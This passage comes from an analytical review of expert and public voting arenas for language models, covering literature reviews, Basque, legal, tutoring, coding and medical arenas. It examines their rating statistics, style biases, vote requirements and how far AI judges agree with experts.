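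In one battle about how to measure success in medical image analysis, an expert preferred draft A on four questions and draft B only for its structure. A single vote would have recorded a win for A but not the expert's preference for B's structure.

The ratings come from about 3,000 expert judgments, each with five verdicts. The table shows the human drafts and the three best AI systems in the main ranking:

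| | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787 | 1633 | 1176 | 1129 |
| Support for claims | 1566 | 1537 | 1106 | 1033 |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 | 1262 | 1178 |
| Research suggestions | 1522 | 1273 | 1323 | 1100 |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 | 1286 | 1136 |

GPT-5.2 was 29 points behind the human drafts in supporting its claims, which predicts a win rate of 46%. It was 249 points behind on research suggestions, where the predicted win rate is 19%.

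On overall usefulness, AI drafts won 208 of their 904 decisive battles against human drafts, or 23.0%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the strongest systems, but the figure covers all the systems. It is also higher than the ratings imply. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.2 should win 22% of its battles against human drafts and every other system 10% or less, so a combined rate of 23% is unlikely. The gaps between the ratings are probably too wide.

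Zhao and colleagues describe the human drafts as expert-written but don't say who wrote them. If the drafts came from the published surveys that supplied the topics, some voters may have recognised them.

Two systems designed for writing literature reviews came closer to the human drafts in a smaller test. The better one, Open Deep Research, was 80 points behind overall but only 12 behind on structure. The systems in the main ranking date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

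The five verdicts varied in reliability. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness and 83% on coverage, but only 64% on structure and 56% each on claim support and research suggestions. The ballot gives more detail, but experts often disagree about some of it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that structure and research suggestions matter most to experts, because the rankings on those questions correlate most closely with the overall ranking (0.99 and 0.96). But their ratings also give a correlation of 0.96 for claim support, and with only ten entries in the ranking, moving one or two systems by a place would change the order of these correlations. In both battles that the paper describes in detail, the draft that won on structure lost overall.

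### Why the votes became a fixed dataset

The team saved the votes as a fixed dataset called LitReviewBench. Each released version keeps the same topics, pairs of drafts and verdicts. A fixed dataset is useful because live votes are hard to repeat and expert votes are too expensive to collect again for every experiment.

Anyone can use the frozen votes to recalculate the ranking or test whether an AI judge would have voted like the experts. The dataset can't rank a new system by itself, because nobody has voted on that system's drafts. To rank one, a developer needs new expert votes or an AI judge, and the team used its votes to build such a judge. Publishing the topics and drafts also brings back the risk of contamination that live questions reduce.

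The main dataset covers only AI research. In a small biology pilot, human drafts again ranked first, followed by systems that search and plan before writing, and then by ordinary language models.

### Separate votes on content and language

Models often write less fluently in Basque than in English, so the fluency of a Basque answer may not match its accuracy. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained Basque versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared them in an arena with two commercial models. About 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in 14 days.

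Voters chose which answer had better content and which had better Basque, and they could call a tie on either. If the two choices conflicted, they answered a third question about which answer was better overall.

| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
| Largest Basque version of Llama | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
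| Original small Llama | 766 | 783 | 722 |

The largest Basque model was only 10 points behind GPT-4o on language, well within the margin of error. On content it was 56 points behind, which gives GPT-4o a predicted win rate of 58%. An overall vote alone would have shown a gap of 47 points, but not that it came mostly from content. This suggests that the developers need a more capable starting model rather than more training in Basque, and Sainz and colleagues also recommend a stronger starting model.

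The arena was open to all Basque speakers, who reported their own proficiency and education. Most described their Basque as native or highly proficient, so they were well qualified to judge whether an answer sounded natural. But the arena, like Chatbot Arena, didn't check whether voters knew the subject of a question, which makes their votes on content less reliable.

The organisers also offered prizes for activity, which attracted some people who voted quickly and dishonestly. The organisers used automatic rules and manual checks to look for these voters and banned those they found. Rewarding people for the number of votes they cast is risky in any arena, since careless votes take less time.

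### Do detailed criteria help lawyers judge?

Asking voters more questions takes more time and doesn't necessarily produce a better ranking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a detailed checklist with a single vote, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the answers, so this was a controlled experiment rather than an arena.

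The researchers instructed Claude to write answers at three levels of quality so that they had an intended order to test against. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer on a checklist that legal experts had written for that task. For other tasks, the lawyers saw answers in pairs and voted for one.

| | Checklist | Pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 scores | 1,530 votes |
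| How often the intended better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The votes look far better and took less than half the time. However, the answers meant to be better were usually also longer. To measure the effect of length, the researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimated that about 66% of the votes' advantage over guessing was associated with length.

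The original advantage was 16.9 percentage points, so removing 66% of it would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the checklist's 54.2%. The comparison is rough because length may have helped the checklist scores too, and length can be part of a good answer.

The experiment shows that detailed criteria can miss differences. On about three quarters of the comparisons for individual checklist items, answers from different quality levels received the same score. The experiment doesn't show whether five votes are better than one, because checklist items are scored one answer at a time, whereas LitReview Arena's voters compared two drafts on every question.

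Harvey, a legal AI company that supplied the tasks for *JudgmentBench*, has lawyers in its internal arena cast one vote and write down their reasons (de la Roche, 2025, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). Staff then sort the reasons into four groups, including trust and presentation. This keeps the choice simple, and the company still learns what the lawyers liked, though people can report only the reasons they notice.

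Harvey's own products came out ahead of the general models. The company reports only that lawyers cast tens of thousands of votes a month, so outsiders can't check how well the votes support each score. A public arena for lawyers, Certera.AI, opened in July 2026 and asks attorneys for their bar numbers. But LawNext's *Percipient Launches Certera.AI, a Blind Head-to-Head Testing Ground for Legal AI* (2026) reports that the arena's operator added results from public test questions to the votes, so the early rankings don't reflect lawyers' preferences alone.

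### Comparing two tutoring sessions

Chatbot Arena sends both models the same messages. This is a poor way to compare tutors, because a good tutor's question changes what the student writes next. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) therefore had people hold a separate conversation with each model.

In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. Each scenario specified a topic, a learning goal and a type of student. The educators talked to two unnamed models, one after the other, and then chose the one that had helped them more. This produced 1,333 pairs of conversations.

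It is hard to judge teaching while playing a student, so the team added a second stage. In it, 206 educators and teaching experts read the conversations, rated each on 25 statements (for example, that the tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly), and then chose the better tutor. Each pair received an average of 3.2 reviews, for a total of 4,306.

Excluding ties, the reviewers preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its comparisons with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When judging which model tutored better, they chose it in 81.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o but only 61.0% of those with ChatGPT-4o, the version then used in the ChatGPT app. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

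The educators who had played students rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which model had better helped them reach their learning goal. The reviewers, asked a similar question about the same conversations, preferred Gemini.

The LearnLM Team attributes this to a conflict between what students find helpful and what teaches them. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a bad tutor. This supports using teaching experts as judges, since students may reward a model for sparing them the work that would help them learn.

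Speed may also have played a part. The educators who talked to the models often complained that one model was slow, and one educator reported waiting ten minutes for a reply. The summary of their comments doesn't name the models, but one of its quotations also appears in another table, which identifies the slow model as Gemini. Reviewers who read the finished conversations didn't have to wait, so the delays couldn't lower their opinion of Gemini.

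Google built the winning model, Gemini, and ran the test. It had recently given Gemini the teaching abilities of LearnLM, its experimental model for education, and the 25 statements came from the same project. Outside teaching specialists helped develop the statements, and hiding the models' names reduced brand bias. But the reviewers rated the conversations against the statements just before they voted, which probably encouraged them to reward the qualities that Google had trained Gemini to have. An independent team could test this by asking some reviewers to vote before they see the statements.

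No actual students took part, so the votes don't show who would have learned more. The LearnLM Team calls for randomised trials to find out.

### Accepting code as a vote

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes from programmers as they do their normal work. It is a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. While someone is writing a program, the extension suggests two ways to continue, one above the other. Tab accepts the upper suggestion and Shift+Tab accepts the lower one, and the extension counts the accepted suggestion as the winner. Anyone who likes neither can keep typing.

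In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. They took a median of seven seconds to decide.

The main gain from Copilot Arena is realism, because programmers chose code they needed at that moment for a file they were already working on. Only 40% of the coding questions on Chatbot Arena included existing code, and only 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in it. Copilot Arena's users mostly worked on tasks such as web pages, data processing and server software. Algorithm problems like those in programming contests made up 18%.

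Accepting code is imperfect evidence of its quality, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion after seven seconds may delete it a minute later or find an error the next day. Users also accepted few suggestions, casting about one vote for every 390 the extension supplied. Chi and colleagues propose that future versions measure how long accepted code stays in the program.

A model's ranking also depends partly on how well the extension's prompting method suits it. Most chat models had learned to write from beginning to end, so they often made formatting errors or repeated existing code when they had to fill a gap. The researchers prompted the models to repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repetition automatically. On a standard benchmark, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73.0%.

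#### The upper suggestion won 86% of the time

Users chose the upper suggestion in 86% of their votes. The extension put the two models in random order, so neither gained an advantage, but such a strong preference for the upper position makes the models look more alike than they are.

If 72% of votes go to the upper suggestion regardless of its content, and the other 28% are careful choices split evenly between the two positions, the upper suggestion gets the observed 86% of votes. A model that wins 70% of the careful choices against another then wins 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70% of all votes, or 55.6%. The real ranking was about this compressed, since its scores imply that the first-placed model, DeepSeek Coder, would win only 55.5% of its battles against the last, GPT-4o mini.

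Users spent a median of six seconds before accepting the upper suggestion and nine before accepting the lower one, which suggests that they didn't usually press Tab by reflex. They may have read the upper suggestion first and accepted it if it was good enough. In that case, many votes would show only that a suggestion was acceptable, not that it was better than the other.

#### Slow models cost votes

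The extension waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, so a model can't win by appearing first. But the slower model then delays both, and users are less likely to accept anything after a long wait.

Chi and colleagues used past response times to estimate the delay for every pair of models. They then showed faster pairs more often, but gave slower pairs a chance to appear. This cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

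#### A different ranking from chat voting

DeepSeek Coder finished narrowly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Codestral, another specialised coding model, came third. The ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. Its correlations with three fixed coding tests were between −0.15 and 0.10.

Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the more realistic tasks. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini did better in the fixed tests, perhaps because their training had included many similar problems. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers at most ten models, so the true correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. Users also tended to choose the upper suggestion, which left the models' scores close together, so small errors could change their order.

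### Voting on a program that runs

Completing a few lines is only a small part of programming. For whole applications, reading the code is often not enough to judge it. *BigCodeArena* describes a request for a gallery website that adapts to screen size. Both models wrote code that looked reasonable, but when the programs ran, one displayed an attractive grid of images and the other's result was worse.

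*BigCodeArena* lets voters run both programs before choosing between them. This favours qualities that voters can see on the screen. A security flaw, or code that is hard to maintain, may not affect the vote.

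## Do experts vote differently from the public?

An expert arena is worth its extra cost only if experts and the public would choose different answers. The best comparison is within a single platform, where both groups vote on the same models under the same rules.

### Expert questions or expert voters?

Since November 2025, Chatbot Arena has had separate rankings for "expert" questions and for questions from eight occupational fields. The company's descriptions differ on whose questions the expert ranking includes. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis from December 2025, it includes only the hardest questions "from expert users". On a help page from March 2026, Arena refers to questions "created by expert contributors". But when LMArena announced the categories, it described them as a test on "expert-level problems, drawn from real work", without specifying who asked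 the questions.

The last description fits the selection best, since the company picks the most demanding 5.5% of questions. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes an older category for hard questions that also sorted battles by the question. Because the company doesn't check credentials, an "expert user" seems to be anyone who asked an expert-looking question. It is often reasonable to guess that such a person is an expert, but a student can paste in an exam problem without being able to judge the answers.

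LMArena compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control switched on. It left out models with scores below 1300. A model's *expert advantage* is its expert score minus its general score:

| Model | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | +85 |
| Qwen3, thinking version (Alibaba) | +64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | +57 |
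| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking version | +52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +9 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | −25 |
| Versions of GPT-4o (OpenAI) | −29 to −39 |
| Gemma models (Google) | −33 to −70 |

The median advantage was +15 for thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, and −9 for the other models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

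The size of any one model's advantage depends on how LMArena aligned the two scales, because only differences between scores within the same scale are meaningful. LMArena calls the expert scores "adjusted" but doesn't explain the adjustment. Comparing two models within each ranking avoids this problem. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1465, which gives Claude an expected win rate of 49% against Grok. On expert questions, Claude led by 105 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 65%.

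LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder questions could produce them even if experts and the public had the same standards. Two models may both answer an easy question well when only one of them can solve a hard one. Hard questions may also spread the scores further apart, which would raise strong models' scores and lower those of weak models such as Gemma. A wider spread can't explain the gap between Claude and Grok, which had almost the same general score, but one of them may have been better at difficult problems.

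The results for thinking models also fit this explanation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compared thinking and ordinary versions of Claude on a different platform. The thinking versions did better on difficult questions but had little advantage on easier ones. However, the voters were the platform's users in general, not only experts.

The expert ranking is also based on far fewer votes. A model with 10,000 votes overall would have about 550 on expert questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 29 points. Claude's 85-point advantage is well outside that margin, but many of the smaller advantages are not.

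### Votes by profession

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, knows more about its voters. The contributors who work for it can use a chat application with many models for free. Occasionally, the application offers them a battle between the model they are using and another one, which they may decline. The ranking based on these votes is called Showdown.

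In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took each user's latest job title from their résumé and used a language model to assign it to one of 12 professional groups. A job title is better evidence of expertise than the wording of a question, though it doesn't show how skilled someone is. The team analysed 108,176 questions from battles between May 2024 and November 2025.

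To test whether profession mattered, the researchers fitted one model to the votes using only style features and another that also included profession. They measured the improvement with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which would be about 209, give or take 20 or so, if profession had no effect. It was 393, and still 305 after they accounted for the topic of the question. Values that high would almost never occur by chance.

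However, the effect is small in a typical battle. If the test used all 108,176 battles, a value of 305 means that knowing the voter's profession changes the predicted win rate by about 1.5 percentage points on average, or 10 rating points. The effect may be much larger for particular professions and models.

Some of this effect could still come from experts asking harder questions. About 61% of the medical questions from healthcare professionals were highly difficult, as were 51% of the legal questions from lawyers and policy professionals. Other users asked hard questions much less often. Adjusting for a broad topic such as medicine doesn't remove this difference, and the team did not report adjusting for difficulty.

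Programming offers a fairer comparison, because engineers' questions were only somewhat harder than other people's. In 32,535 battles about coding, all four Claude 4.5 entries scored higher in software engineers' votes than in votes from users in other professions. Both rankings measured scores relative to Llama 4 Maverick, so the difference could partly reflect engineers liking Llama less. But Claude 4.5 models also gained in Chatbot Arena's expert category.

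The résumés also show how risky it is to infer a voter's profession from a question. Gu and colleagues calculated what share of the questions in each field came from people who work in it:

| Field | Share from professionals | Share for one of their most typical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 11.0% | 24.2% (treatment of severe psychiatric disorders) |
| Law and policy | 3.7% | 16.6% (writing pleadings, motions and briefs) |
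| Technology | 30.4% | 50.0% (managing large-scale infrastructure) |

Even questions about drafting court documents came mostly from people outside the legal professions. Chatbot Arena's users may differ, but if the proportions are roughly similar, people without medical training cast most of the votes in its medical category.

### Do researchers care less about length and citations?

Another approach is to compare which features of an answer voters reward in different arenas. The table gives the weight that style control estimates for each feature in two public and two expert arenas. Each percentage is how often an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature would win against an equally strong model's answer.

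| Feature | Chatbot Arena (public) | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) | MedArena (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (56%) | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) | 0.118 (53%) |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) | – |
| Citations that support the claim | – | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) | – |
| Citations that don't support it | – | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) | – |
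| Bold text | 0.019 (50%) | – | removed | 0.631 (65%) |
| Lists | 0.031 (51%) | – | removed | −0.399 (40%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the first row that SciArena's votes are less biased towards length and therefore more reliable. The extra length is worth about 24 rating points in SciArena, 43 in Chatbot Arena and 58 in Search Arena. The Chatbot Arena figure is from 2024, but LMArena found almost the same weight in 2025.

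These weights are less comparable than they look. Search Arena and MedArena scaled their features the same way as LMSYS. Zhao and colleagues also cite that method but don't state how they scaled theirs.

Even if all four arenas used the same formula, one standard deviation could correspond to a different length gap on each. Suppose it means that one answer is 86% longer than the other on Chatbot Arena, but only 41% longer on SciArena, where both models get the same instruction and the same 30 texts. Voters with the same preference for length would then produce a weight of 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.14 on SciArena. To rule this out, the arenas would have to publish how much their answers vary in length.

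The type of question also affects the weights. In Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most when users asked for an analysis and had no clear effect when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Search Arena's weight for length on simple factual questions was 0.156, which is close to SciArena's figure, although the voters were members of the public. But most of SciArena's questions are requests for explanations and overviews, where the public tends to reward length more, so the type of question doesn't easily explain why SciArena's weight for length is so low.

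Well-educated voters still seem to prefer longer answers. Scale AI reports that 89% of Showdown's users have a college degree and more than half have an advanced or professional one. The left-hand answer won 67% of battles when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Scale AI used the plain difference in tokens, so its results can't go into the same table. If researchers on SciArena do care less about length, their knowledge of the field is a more likely reason than their degrees.

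#### Bad citations

The difference in how voters responded to unsupported citations is harder to dismiss. Irrelevant citations helped an answer on Search Arena, whereas citations that didn't support the claim hurt it on SciArena. The two weights differ by 0.42, with a margin of error of at least about 0.16 based on about 800 conversations from Search Arena and 3,000 votes from SciArena, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

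The categories do not match exactly. SciArena's category includes both irrelevant citations and citations that contradict the claim, while Miroyan and colleagues measured the two separately and found no clear effect for contradictions. Combining them might have lowered Search Arena's weight, but nothing suggests it would have become negative. The two teams also used different language models to check the citations.

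The negative weight doesn't prove that SciArena's voters opened the papers. A model that misreads its sources probably makes other mistakes, and a researcher may reject the answer for those. Irrelevant citations can also be harder to recognise on the open web. Miroyan and colleagues found that some cited pages were only loosely related and some claims went only slightly beyond what the source supported.

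Researchers and the public may also trust different sources. Search Arena's voters favoured answers that cited social media or community sites such as Substack, though each effect was less than two percentage points. By contrast, participants in SciArena's small user study considered blogs and news articles less trustworthy than papers. But Search Arena's questions were often about current events or products, for which a scientific paper would be of little use.

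### What clinicians rewarded

Formatting affected experts' votes on MedArena, which suggests that they did not judge responses on content alone. Bold text had a weight of 0.631, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 65%, while lists had a weight of −0.399. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.30 to 1.01 for bold text and −0.75 to −0.05 for lists.

It may be a mistake to interpret these two weights separately. According to *MedArena*, the software counted a list item wherever it found a hyphen or an asterisk followed by a space. In the markup that language models use, an asterisk followed by a space also occurs at the end of most bold phrases. If the software worked as described, it counted much of the bold text as lists and missed numbered lists. The effects of the two features would then be hard to separate in the regression. An answer with one standard deviation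 more of both would win about 56% of the time, a much less dramatic result.

The effect of length is also unclear. Its 95% interval, from −0.07 to 0.32, includes both zero and Chatbot Arena's 0.25, so clinicians may ignore length or prefer longer answers as much as the public does. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. This difference is statistically significant, but the comparison doesn't control for formatting or model strength. Answers with citations did not win significantly more often.

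MedArena's founders emphasise that the ranking barely changed when they adjusted for style, with the two sets of scores correlating at 0.96. But their supplementary table shows large changes for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and fell behind GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50. With so few votes, these changes are within the margin of error, so they don't show whether style had misled the clinicians.

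#### Reasons and reading time

Clinicians explained 153 of their 1,571 votes. GPT-4o mini sorted the explanations into groups:

- About a third mentioned depth and detail.
- About a fifth mentioned accuracy and clinical validity.
- About a tenth mentioned references and up-to-date guidelines.

The remaining reasons were about presentation or didn't fit any group. The reasons varied by task. For clinical paperwork, 75% concerned depth and detail. For communication with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity, which makes sense because a patient has to understand the explanation.

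Clinicians mentioned accuracy more often than the comments on SciArena did, where the figure was only 5%, but the two teams used different categories, and people who write comments may not be typical voters. A clinician may also mention detail because both answers already seemed correct, so the reasons don't show that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy. There is no matching set of reasons from the public.

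The median clinician took 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers. The average was 2.5 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than 5.5 minutes. *MedArena* contrasts these times with the "few seconds" that most people supposedly spend on Chatbot Arena, but it gives no source for that figure.

Even 55 seconds is a short time to read two typical answers. Together they contain about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which takes about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Most clinicians must have skimmed, unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing, before the clock started. Experts can skim more effectively than laypeople because they know which dose or diagnosis to look for, but they can still miss an error in a part they skip.

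### Giving both groups the same answers

The expert and public arenas differ in much more than their voters. SciArena removed formatting from the answers before voters saw them, gave both models the same sources, and gave its recruited voters an hour of training. Any of these choices could have changed the votes, even with the same people voting.

OpenAI's o3, for example, came first on SciArena but ninth of 13 models on Showdown before any adjustment for style. Scale AI noticed that o3 often returned text without the usual formatting, and o3 rose to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. SciArena's plain-text answers may therefore have helped o3, regardless of how much its voters knew about science. The questions also differed, since Showdown consists mostly of everyday conversation.

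A direct test would show the same answers to experts and laypeople. The checks by Chatbot Arena's founders, Search Arena and *BigCodeArena* did this for a few hundred battles at most, with two or three experts each. They can show roughly how often an expert agrees with the original voter, but they include too few experts to show what experts in general favor. Wu and Aji came closer by giving crowd workers and experts the same deliberately flawed answers. None of the studies discussed so far runs a direct test at scale with real questions from an arena.

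Such a study could take questions from both clinicians and the public, generate two answers to each, and save them. It would then randomly assign each battle to several voters from each of three groups: specialists in the field, specialists in other fields, and laypeople. Including specialists in other fields would help show whether experts vote differently simply because they are well educated or used to reading carefully. Nobody should judge their own question, since they know what they wanted. The researchers could then compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. If two specialists agree 82% of the time, as on SciArena, and a specialist and a layperson agree 80% of the time, expertise makes little difference to the choice.

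The researchers could also randomly vary the formatting and add irrelevant citations to some copies of an answer. This would show directly whether these features sway specialists less than the public. Independent fact-checkers would list the errors in each answer before the voting, because a difference between the two groups' votes doesn't by itself show that the experts are right.

The study would need about 5,000 decisive votes from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a length weight of 0.14 from one of 0.25. That is more than three times as many votes as MedArena collected in eight months.

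## How many expert votes are needed, and can AI judges replace them?

A lead of 35 rating points means the better model wins 55% of decisive votes. Detecting a lead that small takes about 780 decisive votes between the two models. MedArena collected about 24 votes per pair of models, and SciArena about 19.

The figure of 780 gives a study an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (its *power*). It comes from a standard formula, where p is the better model's true win rate:

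n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The first term in the brackets guards against mistaking luck for a real difference, and the second provides the 80% chance of finding one. The number of votes rises steeply as the models get closer:

| Gap in rating points | Better model's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | 80% | 19 |
| 147 | 70% | 47 |
| 70 | 60% | 190 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
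| 14 | 52% | 4,900 |

With 19 to 24 votes, a direct comparison can reliably detect that one model is better only if its win rate is nearly 80% or higher, and leading models are rarely that far apart.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, which they aren't if a few people cast most of them. If each voter judges the same pair ten times, and votes from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs almost 1,500 votes instead of 780.

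### What pooling the votes adds

The Bradley–Terry model gives more precise estimates than these direct comparisons because it also uses votes against shared opponents. When N votes are spread evenly over m similar models, the estimated gap between any two models is as precise as if that pair had N/(m − 1) direct votes.

For MedArena, that is 1,571/11, or about 143 votes per pair instead of 24. For SciArena, it is 20,832/46, or about 450 instead of 19. If a single score per model describes the votes well, these votes are therefore enough to reliably detect gaps of about 80 points in MedArena and about 46 in SciArena.

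The benefit of pooling is limited because each extra model adds another score to estimate from the same votes. Every vote involves two models, so MedArena's 12 models took part in an average of 262 battles each. The rule of thumb ±681/√n gives a margin of about ±42 points for that many battles. The margins in *MedArena* range from about 32 to 55 points for nine of the ten ranked models, and the interval for the tenth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is much wider.

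Reducing the margin to ±10 points would take about 27,800 votes. At MedArena's average pace in 2025, collecting them would take almost 12 years.

Testing fewer models increases precision without requiring more votes. Feng and colleagues compared only four systems in Real-POCQi, so their 1,156 comparisons were equivalent to about 385 direct comparisons for each pair of systems. That is 2.7 times MedArena's figure, with about three quarters as many votes, though the physicians often rated two answers as equal.

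### A specialty winner with 13 comparisons

Splitting the votes by specialty quickly uses up this precision. *MedArena* names the model with the highest win rate in each specialty. The last column below adds an approximate 95% range for that win rate:

| Specialty | Top model | Wins | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85 of 132 | 56–72% |
| Infectious diseases | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |
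| Cardiology | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 27 | 55–87% |
| Radiology and pathology | GPT-4o | 16 of 24 | 47–82% |
| Neurology | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 13 | 36–82% |

A model with an even chance of winning each comparison has a 29% chance of winning at least 8 of 13. If ten equally good models each had 13 independent comparisons, at least one would win 8 or more about 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place in neurology is therefore weak evidence that neurologists should prefer it.

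Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these win rates also don't account for the strength of the opponents, so a model could lead a specialty because it faced weaker competitors there.

### Votes arrive more slowly than new models

MedArena added Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 on 2 April 2025. Seven months later, neither had enough votes for the main ranking. The paper came out in March 2026, four months after the last vote in its data. By then the second-ranked model, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, was 16 months old.

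SciArena had far more votes, but most of them were on older models. The table shows selected models from the ranking of 11 January 2026, with margins from the same rule of thumb:

| Model | Released | Battles | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (1st) | April 2025 | 1,076 | ±21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2nd) | August 2025 | 341 | ±37 |
| GPT-5 (3rd) | August 2025 | 357 | ±36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (4th) | November 2025 | 215 | ±46 |
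| GPT-5.1 (5th) | November 2025 | 200 | ±48 |
| Llama 4 Scout (last) | April 2025 | 2,112 | ±15 |

The model with the most battles finished last, while the newest models had about a tenth as many. o3 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 25 points, but the combined margin of error was about 42, so it's unclear which of them ranks first.

Zhao and colleagues ranked only models with at least 100 votes, which left out nine of the 47. The nine included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and GLM 4.6, all released in September 2025. Some may have been added to SciArena late, but the site also collected votes slowly, at about 1,200 a month between July 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, with votes shared equally among 47 models, a new model would take nearly two years to reach a margin of ±20 points.

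An arena can shorten the delay by retiring weak models early and showing new ones more often. It can also pay for a short study. For Real-POCQi, OpenEvidence invited physicians by email between 16 and 21 June 2026, the week after doctors had asked the questions. The results therefore described current systems, but few of the invited physicians took part. Feng and colleagues add that the cost of repeating expert ratings makes it hard to keep such results current.

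### How often do AI judges agree with experts?

AI judges could remove the delay, because they can vote on thousands of battles as soon as a model comes out. Their votes are useful only if they predict what experts would choose.

Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges with SciArena-Eval, a set of 2,000 votes from SciArena, 500 from each of its four fields. They left out ties and drew equal numbers of votes for the first and second answers, so guessing scores 50%. Each judge saw the question and both answers and had to pick the better answer. The highest-scoring judge, o3, matched the human vote 65.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for o4-mini, 63.2% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 57.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the top scores are too close to separate.

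Two human experts on SciArena agreed 82% of the time. They could also vote for a tie, which gave them more ways to disagree, so the true gap between o3 and a second expert is probably larger than 17 points.

No judge could score 100%, because experts disagree. If each expert picks the majority's choice about 90% of the time, as their agreement rate suggests, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match only about 90% of individual votes. Under the same assumption, o3 picked the majority's choice about 69% of the time.

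Even 65.1% may overstate o3's ability as a judge. o3 was also the top-ranked model on SciArena, so if it favoured its own answers, that bias alone would often have led it to agree with the experts.

All these judges date from 2025. Two other comparisons with experts, LitReview Arena and Real-POCQi, use judges from 2026 and mainly test whether a judge ranks whole systems correctly.

### Why a weak judge can still rank models well

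In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight open models each judge about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles. The judges agreed poorly with the human voters on single battles (Cohen's kappa between 0.15 and 0.23), but the rankings of 55 models based on the judges' votes correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98.

Both results are possible because random mistakes largely cancel out over many battles. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and a judge picks the wrong answer at random in 35% of battles. A's win rate with the judge is then 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 35%, or 53%, so A still ranks above B if there are enough battles. Detecting a 53% win rate takes about 2,200 votes, compared with 190 for a 60% win rate, but this is a small problem when the votes are cheap.

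More votes don't help if the judge's mistakes favour one model. If the judge also has a bias that moves 10% of all battles from A to B, A's win rate falls to 43% and the ranking is wrong. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong result.

The choice of judge can change a ranking a lot. Kargi and Salinas report that on Arena-Hard, a test with fixed questions, one Gemini 2.5 model had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, and so fell from second place to eighth.

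### Human drafts in eighth place

LitReview Arena shows how large such a bias can be. Zhao and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judge 500 of its battles between literature reviews. On overall usefulness, the judge agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' was only 0.47.

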